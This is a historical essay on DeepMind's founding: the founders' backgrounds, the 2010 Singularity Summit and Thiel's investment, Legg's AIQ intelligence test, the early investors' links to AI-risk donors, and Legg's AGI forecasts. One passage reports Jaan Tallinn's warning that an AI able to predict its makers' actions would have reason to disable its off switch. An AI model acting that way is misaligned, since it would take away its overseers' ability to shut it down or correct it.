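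### What each founder brought

Hassabis brought a detailed knowledge of human memory. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain uses the same mechanisms to recall past experiences and to imagine new ones. An AI might plan in a similar way, by storing its experiences and recombining them to predict the results of an action it has never tried.

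In 2018, Australian researchers challenged the findings of his doctorate, and Hodson took this as a sign that the science behind DeepMind was far from settled. That is a fair warning about neuroscience, but it matters less for engineering, because a design inspired by a mistaken theory of the brain can still work. People may also be unable to turn a correct theory into a program.

Legg shared Hassabis's interest in the brain. He had already considered copying the brain in his thesis, and the last dozen slides of the Halloween lecture were largely about it. In March 2010 he argued in an Oxford Martin School seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), that the brain's structure offered useful design insights for AGI. Hassabis had the stronger training in the subject, having spent years researching memory.

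Legg mainly contributed a theory of what they were trying to build, consisting of AIXI and the universal intelligence measure. Neuroscience could suggest how to build it. Both approaches involved reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, as AIXI does in theory and animals do in practice. Reinforcement learning became one of DeepMind's main techniques.

He was also concerned about the danger and knew people who shared that concern. Millicosm calls him Hassabis's link to a new scene that included Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Hutter. Mallaby agrees that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, but adds that Hassabis shared the crowd's assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI.

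Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit of August 2010. If so, he started in about August 2009, more than two months before the Halloween lecture. Either he and Legg were already working together by then, or Hassabis had found the Summit's organisers without Legg's help. "A year" may be a round figure, so this only casts some doubt on the order of events, but it does count against the idea that the lecture alone started the partnership.

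Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, came from outside AI research. He and Hassabis had been friends since their schooldays, when Hassabis told him that the world needed grand simulations to solve its hardest social problems. Hassabis recruited him with a pitch over a poker game, according to a review of Mallaby's book on tianpan.co (2026).

Suleyman's interests were more practical than his partners'. According to Millicosm, Legg talked about radically extending human life and Hassabis dreamed of working out the shapes of proteins, while Suleyman asked nurses what they needed and found that it was better pagers. The same reviewer says Suleyman never believed that superintelligence was coming. The LessWrong reviewer nonetheless credits him with a consistent concern about medium to large dangers from AI, and in later years he pressed harder than the other founders for outside oversight of the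 company's work.

### Why they chose a company

Hassabis said he left the university for lack of funding. "If I had stayed in academia, I wouldn't have had the resources," he told Mallaby, as quoted in The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*. He said he had started DeepMind only because it seemed the best way to start the mission, and that AGI should eventually belong to all of humanity.

He gave this explanation long after the event, when he was rich and saying that he had not done it for the money, so it deserves some caution. Still, it fits what the founders faced in 2010. The work needed a great deal of computing power, and a university group would have had to request it from grant committees drawn from a field that avoided the subject of AGI. Hassabis had also run a company, Elixir, for seven years and knew how to raise money for an idea. When Elixir's demonstration crashed at the games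 industry's biggest festival, he persuaded the backers to pay for the game anyway.

Starting a company was difficult too, because investors expect a product and the founders had none to offer. In Mallaby's judgement, their first product was clearly more than a decade away.

Hassabis had little reason to expect help in London. When he was raising money for Elixir in the late 1990s, a self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader, reasoning that a chess player must be bright. By 2010 Hassabis had heard that investors in California were different, and he set out to reach Peter Thiel through the Summit. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to put money into an AI start-up. That was a slight exaggeration, since by Hodson's figures Thiel supplied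 £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Others were willing to invest after Thiel, though there is no sign that any of them would have done so before him.

The approach to Thiel came before the company formally existed. Hassabis first showed DeepMind's name and logo in public on a slide at the Summit in August 2010 and, according to Hodson, officially founded the company on 15 November. Its stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

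The founders set up their office in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from University College London. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he liked the location because the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing the road nearby. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis thought this fitting because he saw DeepMind as the new Manhattan Project.

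## The 2010 Singularity Summit and the meeting with Peter Thiel

The conference through which Hassabis hoped to reach Thiel took place on the weekend of 14–15 August 2010. An announcement on LessWrong, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), listed the Hyatt Regency hotel as the venue. Hassabis and Legg each gave a talk, and Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky.

### The programme

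The summit's theme suited Hassabis. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, said in a June press release, *The Singularity Summit* (2010), that the conference would shift to neuroscience, bioscience and ways of enhancing intelligence, which he called "the other route to the Singularity", besides AI. Kurzweil would talk about reverse-engineering the brain, and Joe Tsien would describe the rats and mice he had made smarter by altering how their brains learn. The magician and sceptic James Randi would headline alongside Kurzweil.

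The press release named eleven speakers, and neither Hassabis nor Legg was among them. The list was not meant to be complete, but the institute evidently did not expect either man's name to attract attendees.

A LessWrong post, *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up*, lists twelve recorded sessions, including Kurzweil's "The Mind and How to Build One", Goertzel's "AI Against Aging" and Yudkowsky's "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism". None of the twelve titles mentions danger. Speakers may well have raised it, but a newcomer with a plan for building AGI would not have looked out of place.

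### Hassabis's talk

Hassabis called his talk "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Two days before giving it, he explained the idea over Skype to an interviewer for Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010).

Hassabis wanted a middle way between two approaches. Traditional AI researchers had ignored the brain for decades, even though it was the only known example of high-level intelligence. Projects such as Blue Brain in Switzerland and IBM's SyNAPSE were trying to reproduce the brain's wiring in detail without understanding what the wiring did. Hassabis thought AGI was at least 50 years away by that method. Another speaker, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, was far more optimistic about copying brains. According to the press release, he believed people would be able to upload themselves into computers in ten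 years.

Hassabis was interested in what he called "the brain's algorithms", the methods by which it solves problems, rather than in how individual neurons carried them out. A silicon machine might use those methods without physically resembling a brain, just as two computers with different chips can sort a list by the same method. He expected some of the brain's solutions would not be worth copying exactly, because they reflected constraints that silicon does not have.

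Hassabis thought the main gap was between perception and concepts. Deep belief networks and other brain-inspired programs were getting good at perception, and he considered HMAX, a visual recognition system by Tomaso Poggio at MIT, the best of its kind. But nobody had a good algorithm for getting from an image to an abstract idea, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He and his colleagues at University College London were studying how the brain does this, using methods ranging from brain imaging to recordings of single cells. They planned to build the algorithms they found into an AGI.

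Closing this gap did not obviously require a special algorithm. Each layer of a deep network responds to more general features than the layer below, so a network with enough layers and experience might form concepts without any further mechanism. Hassabis doubted that it would, but no system in 2010 could settle the question.

The interview also helps to date his ambition to build AGI. Accounts written after DeepMind's success disagree about whether it began before or after his doctorate. In August 2010, before that success, he told Kurzweil Library that he had chosen neuroscience in 2005 because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. He was promoting a talk on that subject, so he had some reason to make his career sound planned. Still, the interview is better evidence than the later recollections, and it makes 2005 a more likely date than 2009. If so, he had the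 goal about four years before he joined Legg's unit.

One LessWrong reader thought Hassabis's talk was the best of those online, but could not find the slides. Another complained that the camera stayed on Hassabis while he explained a graph. Online viewers could easily have missed the slide with DeepMind's name and logo.

### Legg's talk and the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In "Universal measures of intelligence", Legg presented a version of his universal intelligence measure that could be used to test real programs, which he called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. He said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

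Legg had tested MC-AIXI, the simplified AIXI from his Halloween lecture, on more than 1,000 small environments. Different subsets gave roughly similar scores. A person who tried a few environments found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand. Legg took both results as signs that the set was reasonable. He did not define the environments in the talk, saying that would take a 50-page paper.

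The paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), came out in September 2011 and was much shorter. Legg and Veness described the test in full and released the code. Joel Veness, of the University of Alberta, had helped develop MC-AIXI. Legg listed DeepMind Technologies as his affiliation.

The universal measure gives each environment a weight based on its complexity, K, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness got round this by generating environments at random. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a particular 3-bit program comes up one time in eight and a particular 5-bit program one time in 32. Simple environments turn up more often, so the tester can take a plain average of the agent's results:

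Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(pᵢ, π)

Here N is the number of programs drawn, pᵢ is one of those programs, and V̂(pᵢ, π) is the total reward that agent π collects in a single trial with it. The hats mark estimates.

Up and Alternate, the two button-pressing games from the account of Legg's measure, show why this works. Their programs are 3 and 5 bits long, so a random draw produces Up four times as often as Alternate. In a typical batch of four Ups and one Alternate, the agent that always presses up averages (4 × 1 + 1/2) ÷ 5, or 0.90. The agent that always alternates averages 0.73, and the one that adapts averages 0.95. This gives the same ranking as before without anyone having to calculate the weights.

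The match with the original measure is not exact. Many different programs can produce the same environment, and all of them add to its chance of turning up, though the shortest adds most. The tester also learns only the length of one program for an environment, not its true complexity. But this approach needs far less computation than a 1998 test, which had to run more than two trillion programs to work out the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

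Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read, write, and start or end a loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that some environments would involve chance. The test then works like this:

1. The computer draws random symbols until it reaches the end of a program. It deletes pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left, and discards programs that lack an instruction to read or to write.
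2. In each round, the agent chooses an action. The program reads it, along with the agent's earlier actions if it needs them, and runs.
3. The first number that the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100. The next becomes the agent's observation.
4. If the program takes more than 1,000 steps in any round, the computer discards it. This also deals with programs that would run for ever. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit.
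5. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent starts again in the same environment with every reward reversed, so that gains become losses.
6. The computer repeats all this with thousands of programs and averages the results.

A very simple program might read the agent's action and write it out as the reward. With five possible actions worth −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, a learning agent soon finds that the fifth gives the highest reward, or the first when the rewards are reversed.

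An agent that always chooses the fifth action gains 100 a round in one trial and loses 100 a round in the other, for an average of zero. Any agent that ignores its rewards also averages zero, including one that acts at random. AIQ is stricter here than the original measure. The agent that always presses up did fairly well in the two-game example, but it would score zero on AIQ.

Legg and Veness also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward can never exceed 1, because they could not tell whether a random program would obey it. Reducing the value of later rewards would have given the least weight to the rounds in which an agent had learned the most, so they counted all rewards equally and fixed the length of the trial. That length is also an arbitrary choice, and it affected the results.

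### What the test found

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- **Random** picks actions at random.
- **Freq** keeps the average reward for each action and usually picks the best, ignoring what it observes.
- **Q(0)** learns how much reward each action leads to in each situation.
- **Q(λ)** does the same but passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- **HLQ(λ)**, which Hutter and Legg had devised in 2007, also adjusts its own speed of learning.
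- **MC-AIXI** builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating what might happen next.

In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in this order, with MC-AIXI highest. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost first place because it learned slowly. The other five kept their order. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short trials, but failed.

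They also varied how much MC-AIXI planned and how many recent events it could remember. More planning consistently raised its score. More memory seemed to help only up to a point, but the results were too imprecise to be sure, and longer trials might have shown a further gain.

Scores were hard to estimate precisely because the average settles slowly and MC-AIXI takes a lot of computing power. Legg and Veness sorted programs into groups by features such as length and spent more trials on the groups where scores varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. They also suggested comparing two agents on the same set of programs, so that neither could win by drawing an easier set.

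The results' agreement with expectations is weaker evidence than it looks. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, which scores highest on the universal measure by design, so it should score well on a test that approximates that measure. Its high score shows that the approximation works, but not that the measure captures intelligence. Legg and Veness similarly wrote that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct.

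Legg and Veness were most worried about the choice of programming language. In 2009 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had shown that a badly chosen reference computer can bias the measure towards particular environments. A language built around lists, for example, would favour agents that are good with lists. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape and swapped the order of reward and observation, and found much the same pattern each time. But these were all versions of BF, the only language they tried. They found it encouraging that the first language they tried had worked, since they had not searched for one that did.

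The paper gives no human scores. In a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. AIQ might have the same problem, since the two found many programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. A low human score on such a test would be little evidence of whether machines were close to human ability in the real world.

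A yearly record of the best score on a working test might give people worried about AI some warning of AGI. But a developer could also use the test to pick the winners in artificial evolution, as Legg had proposed in his thesis. With enough computing power, this might produce a very capable agent that nobody had designed to be safe.

### The panel

Legg also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby on a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence" at the institute's conference. Legg and Yudkowsky had quarreled over the order of work two years earlier, and Legg co-founded DeepMind three months after the panel.

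Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all wanted to build AGI themselves. The panel shows that Legg and Yudkowsky were in direct contact during the weekend when Hassabis was trying to reach Thiel, but not that Yudkowsky approved of Legg's plans or even knew of them.

### The approach to Thiel

Hassabis said he had been preparing for the meeting with Thiel for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess and thought this would be his "unique hook in". Cade Metz and colleagues told the story in The New York Times in 2023, and Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retold it.

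Hassabis got his chance at a party at Thiel's house. He started by talking about the bishop and the knight rather than his company. Players usually count the two pieces as equal in value, but the pieces have very different strengths. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but never leaves squares of its own colour. A knight moves only a short distance but can jump over other pieces and reach every square. Hassabis said the best players understood what was special about each.

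Thiel was impressed enough to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day. He later made the first significant investment in DeepMind, about $2.25 million.

In a 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". He also said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast, because he believed that nobody could build a big technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley, but "eventually we convinced him" that London made sense. Thiel may have liked the idea at once and taken longer to accept the location, in which case the chess remark got the founders a hearing but they still had to persuade him about London.

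### Who made the introduction

The accounts agree on the outcome but differ on how Hassabis met Thiel. Business Insider says they first spoke at the party. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, says they met at Yudkowsky's conference and that Hassabis secured Thiel's backing there. Both could be loosely true if the party was part of the Summit weekend, but LittleSis leaves out the next day's meeting.

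Accounts also differ on how Hassabis spent his year of preparation. In 2019, Hodson wrote in The Economist's magazine 1843 that Hassabis spent it trying to get an invitation to the Summit. In the Times account, he spent it preparing to meet Thiel. These were probably parts of the same plan, because he used the Summit to reach Thiel.

Hassabis succeeds through his own planning in both versions and in Mallaby's 2026 account. The three accounts are not independent, because the Times quoted Hassabis and Mallaby interviewed him at length. A founder is likely to remember his own preparation better than a favour from someone else.

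Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a biography of Altman, gives Yudkowsky a larger role. According to an AI-generated abstract of Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), Yudkowsky inspired a DeepMind co-founder and facilitated the company's connection with Thiel. "Facilitated" could mean that he introduced the founders to Thiel in person, or only that he had built the institute whose conference brought them together.

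Yudkowsky was in a position to make a personal introduction, since he was already in touch with both Legg and Thiel. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, described Yudkowsky and Thiel sitting side by side on a panel at the 2009 Summit. Thiel said there that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". But Vassar, the institute's president, moderated that panel and could have introduced the founders just as easily.

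The year of preparation is also consistent with an introduction, since someone may have brought Hassabis to Thiel at the party and left him to make the most of a short conversation. The safest conclusion is that the institute gave the founders their access to Thiel. It is plausible that Yudkowsky introduced them personally, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

The claim that Yudkowsky inspired a founder almost certainly refers to Legg, the founder with ties to the risk community. Yudkowsky may well have influenced how seriously Legg took the danger. He probably had less influence on Legg's technical ideas, which came mainly from Solomonoff and Hutter, or on the decision to build AGI before anyone had solved friendliness. Legg had defended that order of work in arguments with Yudkowsky.

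## Early investors and their ties to the risk community, 2010 to 2013

Thiel met DeepMind's founders in August 2010, but his money took about six months to arrive. By the end of 2013 the company had raised about £41 million in three rounds. In each round it sold new shares, most of them preferred shares, whose owners are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. British companies must report their directors and share issues to Companies House, the official register, so there are dated records to compare with what the investors remember.

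### The first round, February 2011

DeepMind's legal entity began as a shell company called Friars 2022 Limited. A Cambridge solicitor became its director on 23 September 2010, and Hassabis took over on 7 December. Hodson's founding date of 15 November may be the day the shell changed its name.

Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, joined DeepMind's board on 23 February 2011, according to Companies House. DeepMind issued new shares two days later, almost certainly for its first funding round (Series A). Hassabis remembered Thiel deciding to invest at their first meeting, but the six months between that meeting and the share issue left plenty of time for the argument over whether the company could stay in London.

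DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011), a yearly list of shareholders, lists Founders Fund as holding 2,471,998 of the 2,996,998 preferred shares. At £0.5714 each, its shares cost about £1.41 million, or 82 per cent of the £1.71 million round. At the early 2011 exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound, £1.41 million agrees with the $2.25 million reported in The New York Times. Hodson's total of £2 million is higher than £1.71 million, perhaps because he rounded up or included money from outside the round.

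Founders Fund invested nine times as much in DeepMind as Thiel had given the Singularity Institute over the previous year. The two sums are not fully comparable, because Founders Fund also invested other people's money. Even so, DeepMind could now draw on far more of the capital Thiel controlled to build AGI than the institute could to address its worries about it.

Tomaso Poggio, the MIT scientist whose visual recognition system Hassabis had praised before the Summit, bought shares for about £100,000. Three companies bought the rest: Spring Surprise for about £100,000, and Loki Investments and Rockspring for about £50,000 each.

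### Nosek's part

Hassabis's account of the investment is mostly about winning over Thiel, while Mallaby gives Nosek much of the credit. According to Shortform's *#870* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Nosek argued for the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to follow their own convictions, even when others disagreed. Nosek then flew to London for board meetings.

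Both accounts can be true, since Thiel may have liked the founders at once and left Nosek to make the case inside the firm and look after the investment. But the two accounts suggest different motives. Thiel had been interested in friendly AI for years, which might have made him more willing to listen. The case Mallaby describes is ordinary venture capital reasoning, in which a fund makes most of its profit from a few unlikely companies.

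DeepMind turned out to be one of those companies. At the reported sale price of about $600 million, Founders Fund's first-round shares were worth about $90 million, or 40 times their cost. A fund that made ten equal investments and lost everything on nine would still have quadrupled its money with one result like this. An investor could therefore back DeepMind without thinking it likely to succeed, and without any interest in making AI safe.

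Founders Fund's influence on the board is harder to judge. A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders "always held a board majority", in an article republished by Pulse as *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The list of directors does not support this if each had one vote. For most of 2011, Hassabis sat with Nosek and David Gammon, so the founders had one seat in three. Gammon left on 23 December 2011, when Legg, Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn joined, giving the founders three seats in five. Bart Swanson joined in June 2013, which reduced their share to half. The founders may still have had control if the company's rules gave them extra votes, or if they had chosen Gammon and Swanson.

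### The second round, winter 2011–12

DeepMind issued more shares between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists the later preferred shares at £3.5237 each, about six times the first-round price. The company had 10,582,346 shares by then. About 4.2 million of them were new preferred shares, which would have brought in about £14.8 million.

DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) support this estimate. They show a share premium (the amount shareholders had paid above the face value of their shares) of £16.7 million at the end of 2012, close to the two rounds' total of £16.5 million.

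Founders Fund invested again after the first round. It had 4,490,487 shares when Google bought DeepMind, about 2 million more than in 2011. It probably bought the additional shares in the second round, since Thiel had turned against further investment by late 2012. At the second-round price, they would have cost about £7.1 million, nearly half of the money raised and five times what the fund had paid in 2011.

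Tallinn also became involved at this point, joining the board five days before the first of the new share issues. When someone later wrote in an online discussion that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn called the statement "moderately misleading". He had not taken part in the first round, but his fund had invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, or about 164,000 shares. These would have cost £580,000 at the second-round price, and probably somewhat more if the fund bought some of them later.

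### Why Tallinn backed a company he had reason to fear

Tallinn had been concerned about AI for less than three years. He studied physics in Estonia, spent about a decade making computer games and then helped to create Skype, selling his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. In 2009 a lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners kept him from his usual work there. He told the online magazine Edge in 2015 that he had started looking for other important things to do and had come across Yudkowsky's writings. He was struck by the argument that powerful AI would not turn out well unless people worked to make sure it did. He met Yudkowsky in 2009 and began giving money to the cause.

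He did not tell Edge why he had then invested in DeepMind, but he explained how he made such choices. He called himself a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and said he looked for problems where his own contribution would make the most difference. He thought he could do little about inequality or global warming, but a great deal about existential risk because it was so neglected.

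By that standard, a seat on DeepMind's board was attractive. For a fairly small sum, Tallinn could find out how the work was going and argue for caution before decisions were final. He also contributed so little to the second round that withholding his money would probably not have stopped the company.

Tallinn's view of markets gives another reason to want a say inside an AI company. He argued that technology usually does good because customers reward products that suit them, but that this would stop working once a technology became powerful enough or if people developed it outside the market. DeepMind had no product to sell, so customers could not steer it the way its directors could.

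He also admired the Manhattan Project scientists who calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He wanted more such analysis before people tried other dangerous technologies. The scientists could do the calculation because they knew how the bomb worked, but an outsider would have struggled to do the same for an AGI that a private company was building in secret.

There is a good case against his decision, and some of it comes from Tallinn himself. He told Edge that everyone who helps bring a technology about, including its funders, shares responsibility for making sure it benefits humanity. He had also deliberately used his reputation to make existential risk more respectable. The same reputation could make a strange company look respectable to other investors, so his effect on DeepMind's funding may have been larger than his 1 per cent.

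Knowing people at AI companies had also made him calmer, and he described them as "well-meaning and people with good integrity". This may be because he had better information than other worried people, or because it is hard to think badly of colleagues. In the same interview, though, he warned that an AI built with the best intentions could still cause a disaster, and that a machine able to predict its makers' actions would have a reason to disable its off switch.

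The extent of Tallinn's influence is uncertain. He held one of five board seats, later one of six, and no decision is known to have been his doing. Still, investors with 1 per cent of a company do not usually become directors. Elon Musk, who ended up with about three times as many shares, never joined the board. The founders therefore probably wanted something from Tallinn besides money, perhaps his experience at Skype, his contacts or his views on safety.

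He kept supporting work on AI risk while he was a director. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave it about $200,000. He later became less comfortable combining the two roles. In 2021 he led the first investment round of Anthropic, an AI company started by people who had left OpenAI over safety. In 2023 he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation".

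### Why Thiel stopped investing

By late 2012 Thiel did not want to invest more in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. In 2010 he had liked the investment partly because so few people agreed with it. The reviewer could understand the complaint about the price but thought it bizarre to call DeepMind mainstream in 2012.

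For an investor like Thiel, the two complaints are closely related. He could make a large profit in 2011 because other investors had ignored AGI and the shares were cheap. The whole company was worth roughly £3.6 million at the first-round price and about £37 million at the second-round price, when other people paid millions of pounds for a part of it. Most of the public still had not heard of DeepMind, but Thiel was no longer the only investor willing to back it.

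These reasons are financial. If Thiel had invested mainly to make AGI safer, DeepMind's progress should have made him keener to stay involved. However, Founders Fund already had a board seat and was the largest shareholder, so buying more shares might not have given it much more influence. His refusal is therefore only modest evidence about why he first invested.

DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2013) show that it had £13.7 million in the bank at the end of 2012, which was most of what it had ever raised. The company was not about to run out of money, but its plans were becoming more expensive, and Hassabis disliked the time he had to spend on fundraising. According to the reviewer, this pressure was part of the reason DeepMind sold to Google.

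### Musk and the other later investors

DeepMind's third round raised more than the first two combined. The company issued shares in March, April, June and December 2013, according to Companies House, and its share premium rose by £24.7 million over the year. DeepMind raised this money after Thiel had lost interest.

Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind. The company's later backers also included Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and the American entrepreneur Scott Banister. Neither has a known tie to the risk community.

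Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and had been involved with Thiel in PayPal, held his shares through a trust. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014), which records the transfer of the old shareholders' stakes after the sale, lists the trust's holding as 505,051 shares, or 3.1 per cent of the company. After investing, Musk also tried to buy DeepMind himself. In January 2015 he made his best-known gift to the study of AI risk, $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found. Musk therefore invested in DeepMind before he became a major donor, whereas Thiel and Tallinn were donors first.

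Some of the other shareholders in 2014 had no obvious interest in the dangers of AGI. The Duke Endowment, an American charitable foundation, held 90,267 shares. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher at the University of Toronto, held 13,126. A company called Deakin Enterprises held 1,223,421, or 7.5 per cent, but the return does not identify its owner.

### How much the tied investors supplied

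The table shows the main known investors. The percentages are shares of the whole company at the time of the sale, and the sums marked "estimated" are calculated using the second-round price.

| Investor | Money in DeepMind | Money to AI risk organisations | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, through Founders Fund | £1.41 million in the first round, then an estimated £7.1 million; 27.4% | $1,627,000 to MIRI from the Thiel Foundation | Risk organisations, by 2006 |
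| Jaan Tallinn | An estimated £580,000 or more; about 1% | More than $1.6 million to MIRI, including matching funds; about $200,000 to the Cambridge centre | Risk organisations, by 2010 |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 shares; 3.1% | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | DeepMind |
| Tomaso Poggio | About £100,000 in the first round | None known | Does not apply |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 shares; 0.1% | None known | Does not apply |
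| Horizons Ventures | Not established | None known | Does not apply |
| Scott Banister | Not established | None known | Does not apply |

Only Thiel and Tallinn are known to have given money to the risk community before they invested in DeepMind. On these estimates, Founders Fund and Tallinn supplied roughly £9 million of the £41 million, or a little over a fifth. They owned 28 per cent of the shares because Founders Fund had bought so much of its stake when shares were cheap. Including Musk's stake would bring the figure to about 31 per cent.

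These totals combine three years of funding, over which the share from Founders Fund and Tallinn fell sharply. Founders Fund alone provided 82 per cent of the first round. If it bought all its later shares in the second round, the two together provided about half of that round. By 2013 Thiel was no longer interested, so Tallinn was probably the only one of the two still buying, and he can't have supplied more than a few per cent of that year's money.

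Even at the end, Founders Fund had more shares than any single founder. Hassabis had 3,435,605, Suleyman 867,672 and Legg 736,406. The article republished by Pulse opens with the claim that the fund owned more than "all three" founders. This is true of each founder separately, but together they had about 5.04 million shares, roughly half a million more than the fund.

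## Legg's estimates of when AGI would come and how dangerous it would be

Legg had published a date for AGI before Founders Fund invested in DeepMind. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December 2009, five weeks after the Halloween lecture, he wrote that for the past ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

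### The forecast of December 2009

That year Legg tried to make his estimate more exact. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his average was 2028 because he gave the 2030s enough weight to raise it. He was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg based his case partly on the growth of computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, which was slightly too optimistic. The fastest machine in 2020 reached a little under half that speed, and the first to pass the mark came in 2022. He concluded that a shortage of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. He thought researchers still had to find the right algorithms, but faster machines would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms.

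The rest of his case came from neuroscience. As in the Halloween lecture, he was optimistic that neuroscientists would explain how the brain learns from reward, but he thought the cortex would be much harder to understand. He doubted that they would explain it soon enough to be useful, and guessed that machine learning researchers would build a substitute for it within ten years. The large language models of the 2020s came from machine learning and not from an explanation of the cortex, though they used none of the methods he listed.

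In a comment on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, who studied AI risk, objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge made very different predictions, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent sure. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

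Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. But Legg thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was too speculative to help anyone build AGI, though he admitted he had not had much exposure to it.

Shulman had the better argument. People who study AGI usually do so because they already think it possible, so their agreement is weak evidence. But it was hard for Legg to find a better sample, because so many other researchers avoided the subject and may never have thought about when AGI would come. In 2022 he recalled, in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, that people in the field used to roll their eyes and walk away when the subject came up.

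In another 2009 post, about funding safe AGI, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute's approach. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could be safe. He thought relying entirely on such a project meant "almost certain failure". He preferred an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, the organisation would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

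This plan depends on enough time passing between the first serious progress and a dangerous machine. In Legg's own Halloween Scenario, as Wood reported it, a sudden jump would leave little time for the final stage.

### The LessWrong interview of 2011

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor emailed experts to ask how they saw the risks from AI. Legg's answers appeared on the site on 17 June. The introduction described his work on AIXI but did not mention DeepMind, the company he was now running, which aimed to build AGI and had sold shares to Founders Fund less than four months earlier.

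The contributor asked Legg by what years human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no wars or disasters. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

Legg was asked which existential risk would do the most harm to his own long-term goals if nobody tried to prevent it. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. This ranking does not show how likely he thought a disaster was.

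Legg was also asked whether a human-level AGI could make itself vastly more intelligent within hours, days or five years. He thought its builders would probably improve it first, because they would understand how it worked, and that it might then start to improve itself. He did not know how fast this would go. It could be very fast, or it could be impossible if each gain in intelligence needed far more computing power than the last.

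Legg had not changed his mind about the order of work since his quarrel with Yudkowsky in 2008. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before building AGI, he called it a "chicken and egg" problem. He thought some theoretical work was useful, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

This argument supports studying designs more strongly than building them. Researchers could examine a family of designs on paper, look for ones they could show to be safe, and only then build one. Legg could reply that a paper study might miss whatever made the real machine dangerous. But the less anyone can learn without building an AGI, the more dangerous the first one is, and his answer did not address that.

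Legg thought the world should spend much more on reducing the risk from AGI, but warned that extra money alone would probably not help much and might make things worse. He thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, and expected serious study of AGI's dangers to remain on the fringe until more people believed that AGI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that secret panic among companies or governments might lead to an arms race.

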